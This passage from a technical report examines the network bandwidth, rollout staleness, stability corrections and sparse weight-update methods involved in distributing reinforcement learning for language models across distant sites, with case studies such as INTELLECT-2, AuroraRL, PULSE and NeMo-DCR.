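Measured transfers between cloud regions fall within this range. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model took 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon regions, not counting the time to save and load it. If the checkpoint was about 2,000 GB, the average speed was roughly 3 Gbit/s. The transfer used a cloud storage service, which is convenient but much slower than a dedicated fibre could be. A smaller checkpoint of 247 GB took 12.5 minutes by the same route.

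Actors have to receive new weights as well as send their results, so these numbers contradict a common explanation of why reinforcement learning suits slow networks. Kryś and colleagues write that remote contributors "only have to communicate the generated thinking trajectories and their corresponding rewards", and not full gradients, which is correct only for what the actors send. In the earlier pre-training example, an 8-billion-weight model had 16 GB of gradients, and each site sent nearly twice that in a ring with many participants. Replacing the gradient exchange with a full weight broadcast therefore cuts the data on the busiest direction of a site's link by half at most.

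The computers that gather experience (the actors) need to download new weights from the learner, which updates the model, and this can be slow over a home connection. For example, a high-end Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, if they are stored at about four bits each, or 336 GB in total. Downloading that over a 0.5 Gbit/s home connection takes about an hour and a half. The computer could contribute to a run that refreshed its weights a few times a day, but not to one that refreshed them every minute. Developers can shrink the download by sending only the weights that changed, but this requires a technique beyond separating the actors from the learner.

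### What makes slow links tolerable

In the tests by Ruan and colleagues, an actor spent about 45 seconds generating rollouts for an 8-billion-weight model, and the learner spent about 40 seconds on each update. The pre-training example for a model of the same size had 5 seconds of computing between exchanges and needed almost 1,000 Gbit/s to keep the accelerators busy 95 percent of the time. If the actors stop work while new weights arrive, they must receive 16 GB in about 2.4 seconds to meet the same target, which takes 54 Gbit/s. This is about one-eighteenth of the pre-training figure, because the gap between transfers is nine times as long and the message is half as large.

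Overlapping the transfer with work saves about as much again. The actors keep generating with the old weights while the new ones arrive, so the transfer can take the full 45 seconds, and 2.8 Gbit/s is enough. In pre-training, a site can overlap only part of the exchange with work, because it has to wait for the combined gradients. In reinforcement learning, the weights travel in one direction, and the learner can continue without waiting for a reply. The 11-millisecond round trip between distant cities hardly matters over a 45-second transfer.

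One-way delivery also makes it easy for many actors to share a link. In AuroraRL, the learner sends one copy of each update to a chosen actor in each region, which forwards it to its neighbours over local links. Without this forwarding, the link to a region with 100 actors would have to carry 1,600 GB per update for the 8-billion-weight model, instead of 16 GB.

Overlap can't keep actors fully busy when sending the weights takes longer than generating a batch. At 1 Gbit/s, the transfer takes 128 seconds, so an actor that needs new weights for every batch would work for 45 of every 128 seconds, or 35 percent of the time. Large models with short steps also need a lot of bandwidth. LlamaRL's fastest version with 405 billion weights completed a step every 59.5 seconds. If the learner sent the weights in the eight-bit form that the actors used, each distant site would need about 54 Gbit/s, even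 with perfect overlap. That is a sixth of the 324 Gbit/s that Charles and colleagues calculated for ordinary data-parallel pre-training at the same model size. Harder tasks need less bandwidth because generation takes longer. Sheng and colleagues put generation times at hundreds to thousands of seconds, and with 1,000 seconds between updates, the requirement falls to 3.2 Gbit/s.

Overlap is useful only if the learner can train on rollouts from slightly older weights. When Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model this way, its scores on maths problems were comparable to those from the synchronous method. They corrected for the age of the rollouts, and without this correction some runs with 8 and 70 billion weights became unstable.

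Actors also do not depend on one another. In an all-reduce, one missing gradient can hold up every participant, but an actor that fails loses only its own unfinished rollouts. If an actor does not return a result within two to three times the length of a typical attempt, AuroraRL puts the task back on the list. It also gives faster actors more work. For example, if two actors shared 300 requests, one generating 5,000 tokens per second would get 200 and one generating 2,500 would get 100. According to Ruan and colleagues, Composer 2's training continued through partial outages of its actors and test environments without a restart.

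Letting actors work independently makes mixed and unreliable connections easier to use, though it does not reduce the amount of data sent. This independence is lost if all the actors must wait for a common update, as they did in many systems before Laminar. Pre-training can also allow such independence, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets copies of the model train at their own pace.

### The learner still needs fast links

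The learner does the same kind of work as a pre-training cluster, including combining gradients before each update. When IMPALA used several learners, they updated synchronously. AuroraRL distributes its actors across continents but keeps its learner in one well-connected cluster.

Memory is one reason why the learner needs many closely linked accelerators. Wu and colleagues calculate that the weights, the gradients and two sets of numbers for the optimiser together take up four times as much of the learner's memory as the weights alone. The learner also needs room for activations. An actor stores the weights and the intermediate results it has computed for the text so far. In the fastest 405-billion-weight version of LlamaRL, the learner split each copy of the model among 16 accelerators, while an actor used eight. An actor for a model of this size therefore also needs several accelerators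 with fast links between them, although these can fit in a single server.

Splitting the learner between two sites would bring back the traffic of data-parallel training, possibly several times per cycle. As Sheng and colleagues describe, the learner commonly divides a batch of rollouts into smaller parts and updates the weights after each one, but sends them to the actors only at the end. If it made eight updates per cycle on the 8-billion-weight model, the two sites would exchange 16 GB of gradients eight times for every 16 GB of weights they sent to the actors. At 10 Gbit/s, the eight exchanges would take 102 seconds in total, compared with about 40 seconds of computing. A developer could try low-communication training to reduce this traffic, but Ruan and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

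### How much of a run can move

The share of a whole training run that actors can do at distant sites is

movable share = reinforcement learning's share of training × rollouts' share of reinforcement learning

The shares for rollouts and training must use the same measure, and the choice of measure makes a large difference. Rollouts take most of the elapsed time. Jiang and colleagues say that rollouts take over 70 percent of the time in training for tasks with several rounds of tool use. Sheng and colleagues report up to 83.1 percent for reasoning tasks, in systems that alternate between generating and training.

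Generation's share can be much smaller when measured in FLOP. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the learner uses every rollout once, generation accounts for two of every eight FLOP, or 25 percent. The share rises if the learner discards rollouts, which it may do when all attempts at a task earn the same reward and so have an advantage of zero. If it discarded three out of four, generation would account for 57 percent.

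Generation takes so long because the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the accelerators have to read the weights from memory, and they spend much of their time waiting for these reads. They are also partly idle while the last long rollouts finish. Kryś and colleagues cite a ratio of 1,000 forward passes to each backward pass, which can be misleading because a forward pass in generation handles one new token per rollout, while a backward pass handles thousands of tokens together.

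For a company deciding where to put its accelerators, the most useful measure is the share of accelerator time spent on rollouts. LlamaRL's 405-billion-weight version used half its accelerators for rollouts. In a system where all the accelerators alternate between rollouts and updating the model, rollouts can take up to 83 percent of elapsed time, and therefore the same share of accelerator time.

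Reinforcement learning's share of the whole run is harder to establish because leading developers do not routinely publish it. Sheng and colleagues mention that xAI expanded one reinforcement learning job to 200,000 GPUs. This suggests that the share can be substantial, but it also depends on how long the GPUs ran, which their number does not show. The shares in the left column below are therefore hypothetical.

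| Reinforcement learning's share of training | Movable if rollouts are 25% of it | Movable if rollouts are 50% | Movable if rollouts are 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 66% |

If reinforcement learning took half of the accelerator time and rollouts took half of that, a company could move a quarter of the run to distant actors. But pre-training comes first and needs its accelerators all at once, so the company would still need a large site, or several with very fast links, and could not make its largest site a quarter smaller. Once reinforcement learning began, the actors could work elsewhere, and the company could use much of the large site to start pre-training the next model.

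## How old the experience may be

If actors keep working while new weights travel to them, the learner receives attempts made by an earlier version of the model. In most experiments a few steps of lag did little harm, but runs with more lag have collapsed, sometimes after a promising start. A learner that tolerates more lag can use slower links.

### Why old rollouts mislead the learner

If a learner has made 100 updates and trains on a rollout generated with the weights from update 94, the rollout's staleness is 6. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) defines a rollout generated with the weights from step *t* − τ and used at step *t* as having a delay of τ steps. Published figures are hard to compare because a "step" can mean a single update or all the updates made from one batch of rollouts.

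Old rollouts bias the update because they reflect what the model used to do. Suppose the old weights solved a problem in one of four attempts. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If the current weights solve the problem three times in four, a fresh batch would give each success 0.25 and the one failure −0.75. Training on the old batch therefore strongly reinforces a solution the model has mostly learned and only weakly penalises the mistakes it still makes.

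### Reweighting old rollouts

The usual correction starts from the importance ratio, which compares how likely the same token is under the two sets of weights:

ρ = probability under the learner's current weights / probability under the actor's old weights

If an actor chose a token with probability 0.20 and later updates raise that probability to 0.21, then 0.24, then 0.30, the ratio of the new probability to the original rises from 1 to 1.05, then 1.2, then 1.5.

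Multiplying each old rollout's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old probability restores the right mix. Suppose the old weights gave token A a probability of 20 percent and token B 80 percent, while the current weights give them 30 and 70 percent. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.875. A hundred old rollouts contain 20 As and 80 Bs, which count as 30 and 70 after multiplication.

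A whole rollout is harder to correct, because its ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1 percent more likely, the product would be about 21,000, and that one rollout would outweigh the rest of the batch. Practical methods therefore limit the ratio, which introduces some bias.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does this by clipping. GRPO, a variant that compares attempts at the same task, applies the same formula to each token separately. For a token with advantage *A*, the learner tries to increase

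min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where "clip" moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If *A* is 0.75 and ρ is 1.5, the two terms are 1.125 and 0.90. The formula takes 0.90, which no longer changes with the weights, so this token adds nothing to the gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8, but nothing limits a high ratio. If *A* is −0.25 and ρ is 100, the result is −25, large enough to disrupt an update.

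IMPALA, the 2018 system for video games, uses a different correction called V-trace. Its learner also trains a value function *V*, which estimates the future reward from a given state *x*. V-trace computes an improved target for that estimate from old experience:

target for *x*ₛ = *V*(*x*ₛ) + Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ × (*c*ₛ × … × *c*ₜ₋₁) × ρ̂ₜ × (*r*ₜ + γ*V*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*x*ₜ))

The sum runs over the steps *t* from *s* onwards. The last bracket measures how much better a step turned out than *V* predicted, where *r* is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. Both ρ̂ and *c* are importance ratios truncated at a maximum, commonly 1. The cap on *c* keeps the product from growing too large, but the product can still shrink towards zero, and late rewards then barely affect the estimates for early steps. The cap on ρ̂ introduces bias. In the example with tokens A and B, it cuts A's ratio from 1.5 to 1, so the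 hundred rollouts count as 20 for A and 70 for B, or 22 and 78 percent. The learner then estimates values for a policy between the old one and the current one.

### How much delay the lag can hide

If the learner accepts rollouts up to *S* training steps old, it can hide the delivery of new weights when

delivery time ≤ about *S* × time per training step

For the 8-billion-weight model with 40-second steps, sending the full weights at 1 Gbit/s takes 128 seconds, or 3.2 steps. If only the transfer time counts towards the weights' age, an actor that may use weights up to four steps old could keep working throughout the transfer. This is optimistic, because the weights continue to age after they arrive, until the next version replaces them.

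Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, work out the requirement more carefully for a system with a central learner and actors spread over a wide-area network. The learner publishes its weights every κ steps. Each step takes *T* seconds and uses *R* rollouts, delivery takes *D* seconds, and the actors together produce μ rollouts per second. Between two publications, the learner spends κ*T* seconds and uses κ*R* rollouts. On the cautious assumption that actors produce nothing from the new weights until delivery ends, they have κ*T* − *D* seconds to generate these rollouts. To keep the learner busy, they need

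μ ≥ κ*R* / (κ*T* − *D*)

In the tests with an 8-billion-weight model, a step took just over 1,600 seconds, and a separate test of delivery took 1,437 seconds. The table rounds these times to 1,600 and 1,440 seconds. Its figures are calculated assuming that each step needs 2,048 rollouts and each actor finishes one every four seconds.

| Steps between publications (κ) | Greatest lag (*S*) | Rollouts needed per second | Actors needed |
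|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.8 | 52 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.83 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.56 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.41 | 6 |

Publishing after every step leaves the actors only 160 seconds to work, which is why ECHO-2 requires *S* to be above 2. Most of the gain comes from the first extra step of lag, and going from 6 to 11 saves only one actor.

The greatest lag here is κ + 1 steps because delivery takes less than one step. In general, the lag is at most κ + ⌈(*D* + *R*/μ)/*T*⌉ − 1, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For the model with 40-second steps and a 128-second delivery, publishing every four steps with just enough actors can produce a lag of up to seven steps, nearly twice the limit from the simple condition.

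When Song and colleagues varied the number of actors, the learner's idle time fell to nearly zero at close to the predicted number of actors. They also trained the 8-billion-weight model on maths problems at four settings of *S*. Reward and accuracy stayed within roughly 5 percent of a synchronous run when *S* was 3, 4 or 6, but training became unstable when it was 11. Each step includes two updates, so the lag measured in updates was larger than *S*.

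A broader comparison at *S* = 3 covered five maths benchmarks. At 8 billion weights, the model trained with ECHO-2 averaged 35.8, against 35.3 for the one trained with the synchronous system. At 4 billion, the averages were 33.6 and 34.1. Scores on individual benchmarks differed much more. The larger model scored 23.3 with ECHO-2 and 29.0 with the synchronous system on one set of olympiad problems, but 39.5 and 32.3 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Because the gaps go both ways, they look more like noise than an effect of lag, but lag could still lower scores slightly without this comparison revealing it.

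### When lag makes training collapse

The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps, because ten small updates may change a model less than one large one. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, using GRPO without extra corrections for lag. The actors' weights were refreshed every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the staleness rose from zero to 7, 15 or 31 and then reset. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed. Both model sizes gave the same results.

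| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halved the highest stable learning rate. In the accompanying theory, the bias in the update is likewise at most a constant times the lag times the learning rate, under certain smoothness conditions.

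Once a run was past the boundary, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Lowering the rate slightly may therefore only postpone the collapse. Unstable runs often improved before they failed. Lower rates did stabilise training further from the boundary. With a refresh every 32 updates and rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or less, the 3-billion-weight model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. But most settings had only one run, and an 8-billion-weight model took twice as long to collapse at the same learning rates, so developers cannot apply these thresholds to other models.

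Lag can reduce quality even when training doesn't collapse. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16, with total updates held at 1,600. Even at 16, a statistical test accepted 80 to 95 percent of the old tokens as consistent with the current model, which helps explain why the damage is often gradual. *BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, greater lag made the model's outputs lose variety faster and made clipping discard more tokens.

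Training on older rollouts can be worthwhile when rollouts are scarce. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes training on one fixed set of rollouts. Dividing the set into small batches allowed 1,259 updates and gave an average score of 44.2, while large batches allowed 157 updates and gave 41.9, so the benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from using older rollouts. Allowing more lag can also speed up training. On *RLAX* (2025), a system for training on TPUs, raising the permitted lag from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, and reward rose faster per hour. RLAX's developers warn that the effect depends on the task and needs testing before each full run. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended limit of eight steps, which is a sensible starting point but not a generally safe limit.

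### INTELLECT-2

The best-documented attempt at reinforcement learning over the public internet is INTELLECT-2, a model that Prime Intellect trained in 2025. According to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the company started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming tasks. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a small penalty for missing a length given in the prompt.

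The learner ran on a trusted central cluster, while volunteers supplied the actors, some on consumer GPUs. For each step, the learner used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems and made eight updates. It then sent the new weights (62 GB) to relay servers, which passed them on to the actors. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s, so the actors worked with weights at least two steps old. This was a lag of at least 16 updates when a step began and at least 23 by its last update.

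A delay of two steps was only just enough to keep the learner busy. In the experiment with shorter answers, the learner had enough checked rollouts 22 minutes after a broadcast ended, or 36 minutes after it began, while two learner steps took 44 minutes. With longer answers, the wait was 43 minutes and two steps took 42. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time in either case.

Anyone could contribute an actor, so the system had to catch people who ran a less demanding model or invented results. Its main check, TOPLOC, required each actor to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Checking text this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator processes all the tokens together. The system also checked for answers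 cut short to save computation and for tokens the model was unlikely to have chosen. It assigned problems by a fixed formula so contributors could not pick easy ones. Validators tested a random sample of submissions, and contributors who failed were fined and expelled.

The actors used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the learner, or 82 percent of the total, compared with the 25 percent expected when the learner uses every rollout once. One reason is that the system threw away problems on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward, and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones.

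Stability was a harder problem than bandwidth. Tokens with negative advantages and very high ratios caused sudden spikes in the loss, so the team capped the ratio at 4 for those tokens. In the earlier example with a ratio of 100, the cap changes the result from −25 to −1. The team also limited the size of each gradient. These measures delayed the instability at 32 billion weights but did not prevent it.

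| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Critics have since said that INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its base model, or fell below it. Prime Intellect's own results largely support this. The largest gain, on the AIME, was worth less than one of the 30 problems set each year. The score for following instructions fell, and the model did not learn to keep to the requested length.

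Distance was probably not the main cause. Song and colleagues repeated the short-answer task for 100 steps with the same base model, using 76 consumer GPUs over a wide-area network. The rewards closely followed those of a run that used Prime Intellect's software and actors on a fast local network. Jaghouar and colleagues blame the narrow training data and the base model, which earlier reinforcement learning had left with little room to improve. QwQ-32B also became unstable sooner than another 32-billion-weight model derived from the same pre-trained model.

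The evidence on lag is weaker. Before the main run, Prime Intellect found that up to four steps of lag made no difference to the reward, but it tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The comparison on QwQ-32B used asynchronous training on both sides, so it does not isolate the effect of lag. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and rollouts 16 to 23 updates old, INTELLECT-2 would also be past the point where the small Llama models collapsed. That threshold may not apply to a different model with extra safeguards, but lag could have contributed to the instability. A synchronous run at 32 billion weights would test this directly.

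### When the same weights give different probabilities

Actors usually run software built for fast generation, such as vLLM, while learners run software built for computing gradients. The two may add numbers in a different order or round them differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The importance ratio is then wrong even without any lag.

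*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats this discrepancy and staleness as separate sources of error. Suppose an actor gives a token a probability of 0.200, while the learner's software gives 0.210 with the same weights. Later updates raise the learner's probability to 0.231. The ratio of the learner's probability to the actor's is then 1.155, the product of 1.05 from the software and 1.10 from the updates. Faster links would reduce only the error from the updates.

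INTELLECT-2's developers found vLLM's probabilities numerically unstable, so their learner recalculated them with its own weights at the start of each step. The ratio therefore starts each step at exactly 1 and corrects only for the eight updates within that step. It no longer reflects that the rollouts came from different software and older weights. In tests of *RLAX* with QwQ-32B, a different method of recalculating the probabilities suppressed swings in the gap between actor and learner and made training smoother.

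### Router replay

Small numerical differences do more damage in a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the actor's software scores expert 7 at 1.01 and expert 5 at 1.00, and only one of them can be chosen. If the learner's software reverses their order, the token passes through different weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that this can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

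*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a remedy called rollout routing replay. The actor records which experts it used for each token, and the learner uses the same ones. The learner still calculates how much each expert contributes from its own current scores, so the router can continue to learn:

share of expert *e* = exp(*z*ₑ) / sum of exp(*z*ᵢ) over the recorded experts

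where *z* is the learner's score for an expert. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stability that was specific to its mixture-of-experts design. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), the best combination with replay scored 34.00 at a lag of one and 33.13 at a lag of eight.

Replay becomes less suitable as rollouts get older, because training may have since improved the router's choice of experts. *PR2* (2026) points out that forcing the old choice can keep gradients from reaching the experts that the updated router would select. Replay also does not correct differences in the experts' own weights, and *Miles v0.1* warns that it may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch.

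The record also makes rollouts much larger. For every token, it lists one set of experts per expert layer, in addition to the eight bytes for the token and its probability. The table estimates the effect for a model with 60 expert layers and the earlier batch of 4,096 rollouts of 16,000 tokens each.

| What the actors send | Bytes per token | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Token and probability | 8 | 0.5 GB |
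| With one expert per layer, one byte each | 68 | 4.5 GB |
| With eight experts per layer, one byte each | 488 | 32 GB |
| With eight experts per layer, four bytes each | 1,928 | 126 GB |

One byte can identify an expert if a layer has no more than 256. If each token uses eight experts per layer, recording them increases the upward flow about 60-fold, and the batch takes 26 seconds to reach the learner at 10 Gbit/s instead of less than half a second. The batch is still much smaller than the 2,000 GB of weights that each actor site needs for a trillion-weight model. But if the developer could shrink the weight updates a hundredfold, to 20 GB, the rollouts would become the larger flow.

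## Sending only the weights that changed

Sending only the weights that changed can realistically reduce the data sent a hundredfold. After one step of reinforcement learning, typically 97 to 99 percent of the weights that an actor uses are unchanged, so the learner can send only the rest. One company has trained a model with a trillion weights this way, with actors on two continents. Most weights stay the same because computers round small updates away, so the reduction is smaller when updates are larger or the number format is more precise.

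### Why so few weights change

The learner usually keeps a precise master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, and the optimiser updates that copy. For the forward pass and for the actors, the learner rounds each weight to BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. An update changes the weights the actors use only if it moves a master weight far enough to change its rounded value.

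BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. For a weight between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the distance between neighbouring values is

gap = 2ᵉ⁻⁷

A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.031), so neighbouring values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. Every master weight from 0.01996 to 0.02008 rounds to the same stored value, 0.02002. Suppose an update adds 0.000001. If the master weight is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the chance that it crosses the upper edge is

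0.000001 / 0.00012 ≈ 0.8 percent

When an update to a weight doesn't change the actors' copy, the master copy still keeps it. Repeated updates in the same direction therefore add up, and would change the actors' copy about once every 120 steps.

The optimiser makes updates of this size typical. Adam and its variant AdamW divide a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so the update is usually close to the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. In reinforcement learning, that rate is often around 0.000001. The gradients themselves are not sparse, as Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of them were non-zero at each step.

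The table repeats the calculation for other weights and update sizes. The last column is typical of pre-training.

| Weight | Gap between stored values | Chance of a change, update of 0.000001 | Update of 0.000003 | Update of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 13% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 3.3% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 20% |

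Jiang and colleagues found that an average of 0.6 to 1.2 percent of weights changed per step over the first five steps in six open models, using a learning rate of 0.000001. Ruan and colleagues report 1 to 3 percent, including 0.96 percent for Qwen3-8B, 1.85 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.56 percent for Llama3-8B.

The close match with 0.8 percent is partly luck, because two effects offset each other. Many weights are smaller than 0.02 and change more easily, but most real updates are also smaller than the learning rate, partly because gradients that keep changing sign cancel out. In Qwen3-8B, 83 percent of the updates were between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, and 15 percent were exactly zero.

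The share of weights that change also varies during training. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on two Qwen3 models, it rose to about 2 percent in steps 6 to 15. Miahi and Belilovsky found that it averaged about 1 percent and never exceeded 2 percent over 400 steps with a learning rate of 0.000003.

About 1 percent of the weights changed at each step, but after eight steps fewer than 2 percent differed from their starting values. A learner that publishes every eight steps therefore sends at most about a quarter as many values as one that publishes every step, but its actors work with older weights.

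### One update, step by step

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, or 16 GB in BF16, and 1 percent of the stored values change.

1. **Compare.** The learner keeps the last published weights in ordinary computer memory. It compares them with the new ones bit by bit and finds 80 million differences.
2. **Encode.** The new values take two bytes each, or 160 MB. Listing each position as a four-byte number would add 320 MB, so the learner sorts the positions and records only the gap from each one to the next. The average gap is 100, and any gap below 128 fits in one byte. The positions then take about 100 MB.
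3. **Compress.** A general-purpose compression program shrinks the message further. The learner adds a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data.
4. **Send.** The learner can send the first part of the message while it is still encoding the rest.
5. **Apply.** Each actor checks that it has the version on which the update builds, then writes the new values over the old ones. It usually does this between batches, so that no rollout mixes two versions.

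Even before compression, the message is about 60 times smaller than the full model.

A lost message causes more trouble when the learner sends only changed weights than when it sends all of them. An actor that has version 40 and misses the update to version 41 cannot use the update to version 42, because it lacks the earlier changes. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSE, the learner also publishes a full copy of the weights every 50 updates. An actor that has fallen behind downloads the latest full copy and applies the later updates in order. For a model with 7 billion weights on a 400 Mbit/s link, a normal update takes 3.9 seconds to download, apply and check, while a full copy takes 281 seconds. AuroraRL's actors can download just the updates they missed, so an actor five versions behind needs to download about 1 GB for a model with 8 billion weights.

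### Why the copy must be exact

Each update builds on the previous one, so an error in an actor's copy can persist through many versions. The actor would then generate rollouts with weights slightly different from those the learner has on record. This would add to the mismatch in token probabilities that can make training unstable. Exact copies are also easy to verify, because changing even one bit gives a different hash.

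Sending the difference between the old and new values, for the actor to add, can introduce errors. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a weight falls from 1.00 to 0.0123. The difference, −0.9877, rounds to −0.988, and adding it to 1.00 gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123. AuroraRL sends differences, and Jiang and colleagues classify this method as inexact, although Ruan and colleagues describe their updates as bit-exact. The disagreement matters for very few weights, because the difference needs no rounding if the old and new values have the same sign and are within a factor of two of each other. At these learning rates, only weights very close to zero change by more than that.

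PULSE avoids the problem by sending the new values. NeMo-DCR, which Jiang and colleagues developed, mostly sends a mask that marks which bits to flip. If the last four bits of a weight change from 0001 to 0010, the mask is 0011. Small updates rarely affect the leading bits, so the masks consist mostly of zeros and compress well. In tests where 3 or 5 percent of the weights changed, messages with masks were 38 to 40 percent smaller than messages with new values.

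Resending a mask is risky because applying it twice flips the same bits back and restores the old weight. If an actor fails partway through an update, the learner cannot determine which masks were applied. On a retry, NeMo-DCR therefore sends the new values instead of masks, which gives the right result whether or not the earlier masks took effect. Actors start generating with the new version only after all of them have confirmed that they have it.

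### What the tests measured

The published results range from real training runs to projections.

| Result | Model size, in weights | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE: 108 MB per update instead of 14 GB | 7 billion | Measured over the public internet |
| AuroraRL: 79 times less data per update | 8 billion | Measured between the United States and Canada |
| AuroraRL: at most 8.91% slower than a single site | 4 to 14 billion | Measured runs against a calculated baseline |
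| NeMo-DCR: updates arrive 7 times faster than with the rival system AReaL-DTE | 30 and 235 billion | Measured between two cloud regions, with real updates |
| NeMo-DCR: updates arrive 12 to 40 times faster than full weights | 30 billion to 1 trillion | Stress test with artificial updates |
| NeMo-DCR: training steps 1.4 to 1.5 times faster | 1 trillion | Projection |

Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSE with a learner on a single accelerator and actors run by anonymous volunteers. They trained one model on maths problems and another on programming, three times each. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks, and every update passed its hash check. The test shows that the updates work reliably over the internet. However, sending full copies would probably have worked too, because the learner published new weights only about every six minutes and its 400 Mbit/s link could have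 carried a full copy in under five minutes.

Ruan and colleagues put more strain on the network in their tests of AuroraRL, placing the learner in the United States and the actors in Canada, with a link that varied between 0.5 and 1 Gbit/s. For the 8-billion-weight model, each update shrank from 15.6 GB to 202 MB, and preparing and sending it took 7 to 12 seconds, while the actors were generating rollouts. Five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the learner sent all the weights. If an actor spends 45 seconds on each batch, as in the earlier example, the link needs 36 Mbit/s instead of 2.8 Gbit/s.

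Across three model sizes, AuroraRL processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as the system that sent full weights. Splitting the full transfer among several parallel connections, which makes better use of a long-distance link, narrowed the advantage to between 1.5 and 6 times. Sending less data did not noticeably affect quality. After 800 steps, a 4-billion-weight model scored 90.6 percent on a set of maths problems when only the changed weights were sent, and 90.4 percent when full weights were sent.

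The comparison with a single site is less direct, because Ruan and colleagues estimated the speed of a single-site system instead of running one. They took the timings of AuroraRL's own runs and replaced the transfer times with those of an 800 Gbit/s network. By this calculation, AuroraRL was 1.31 to 8.91 percent slower than a single-site system. This is a reasonable estimate of the delay caused by the slow link, but it doesn't account for any other difference between one site and two.

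AuroraRL also slowed down relatively little when the actors were farther apart. Spreading four actors across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, rather than keeping all four in Canada, reduced its speed by 13.7 percent, compared with 83 percent when full weights were sent.

### Larger models

Sending only the changes is harder for large models, because the learner and the actors divide the weights among their accelerators differently. The learner might split a matrix by rows and the actors by columns, so a position in one arrangement doesn't identify the same weight in the other. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier system called SparseRL-Sync assembles and converts every changed matrix in full before picking out the changes. NeMo-DCR instead gives each change its position in the standard Hugging Face file format, which the software on both sides can already read. For two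 large mixture-of-experts models, it could translate over 96 percent of the data directly and had to assemble only the rest.

Jiang and colleagues tested NeMo-DCR between two Amazon cloud regions, with 32 accelerators for the learner and 64 for the actors. Traffic to or from each server peaked at 5 Gbit/s. They used real updates for models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. The average times below run from comparing the weights to finishing the update.

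| System | 30 billion weights | 235 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo-DCR | 5.2 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
| AReaL-DTE | 36.2 seconds | 208.7 seconds |
| PULSE | 103.6 seconds | 793.4 seconds |
| ByteCheckpoint (sends all the weights) | 368.1 seconds | 2,836.9 seconds |

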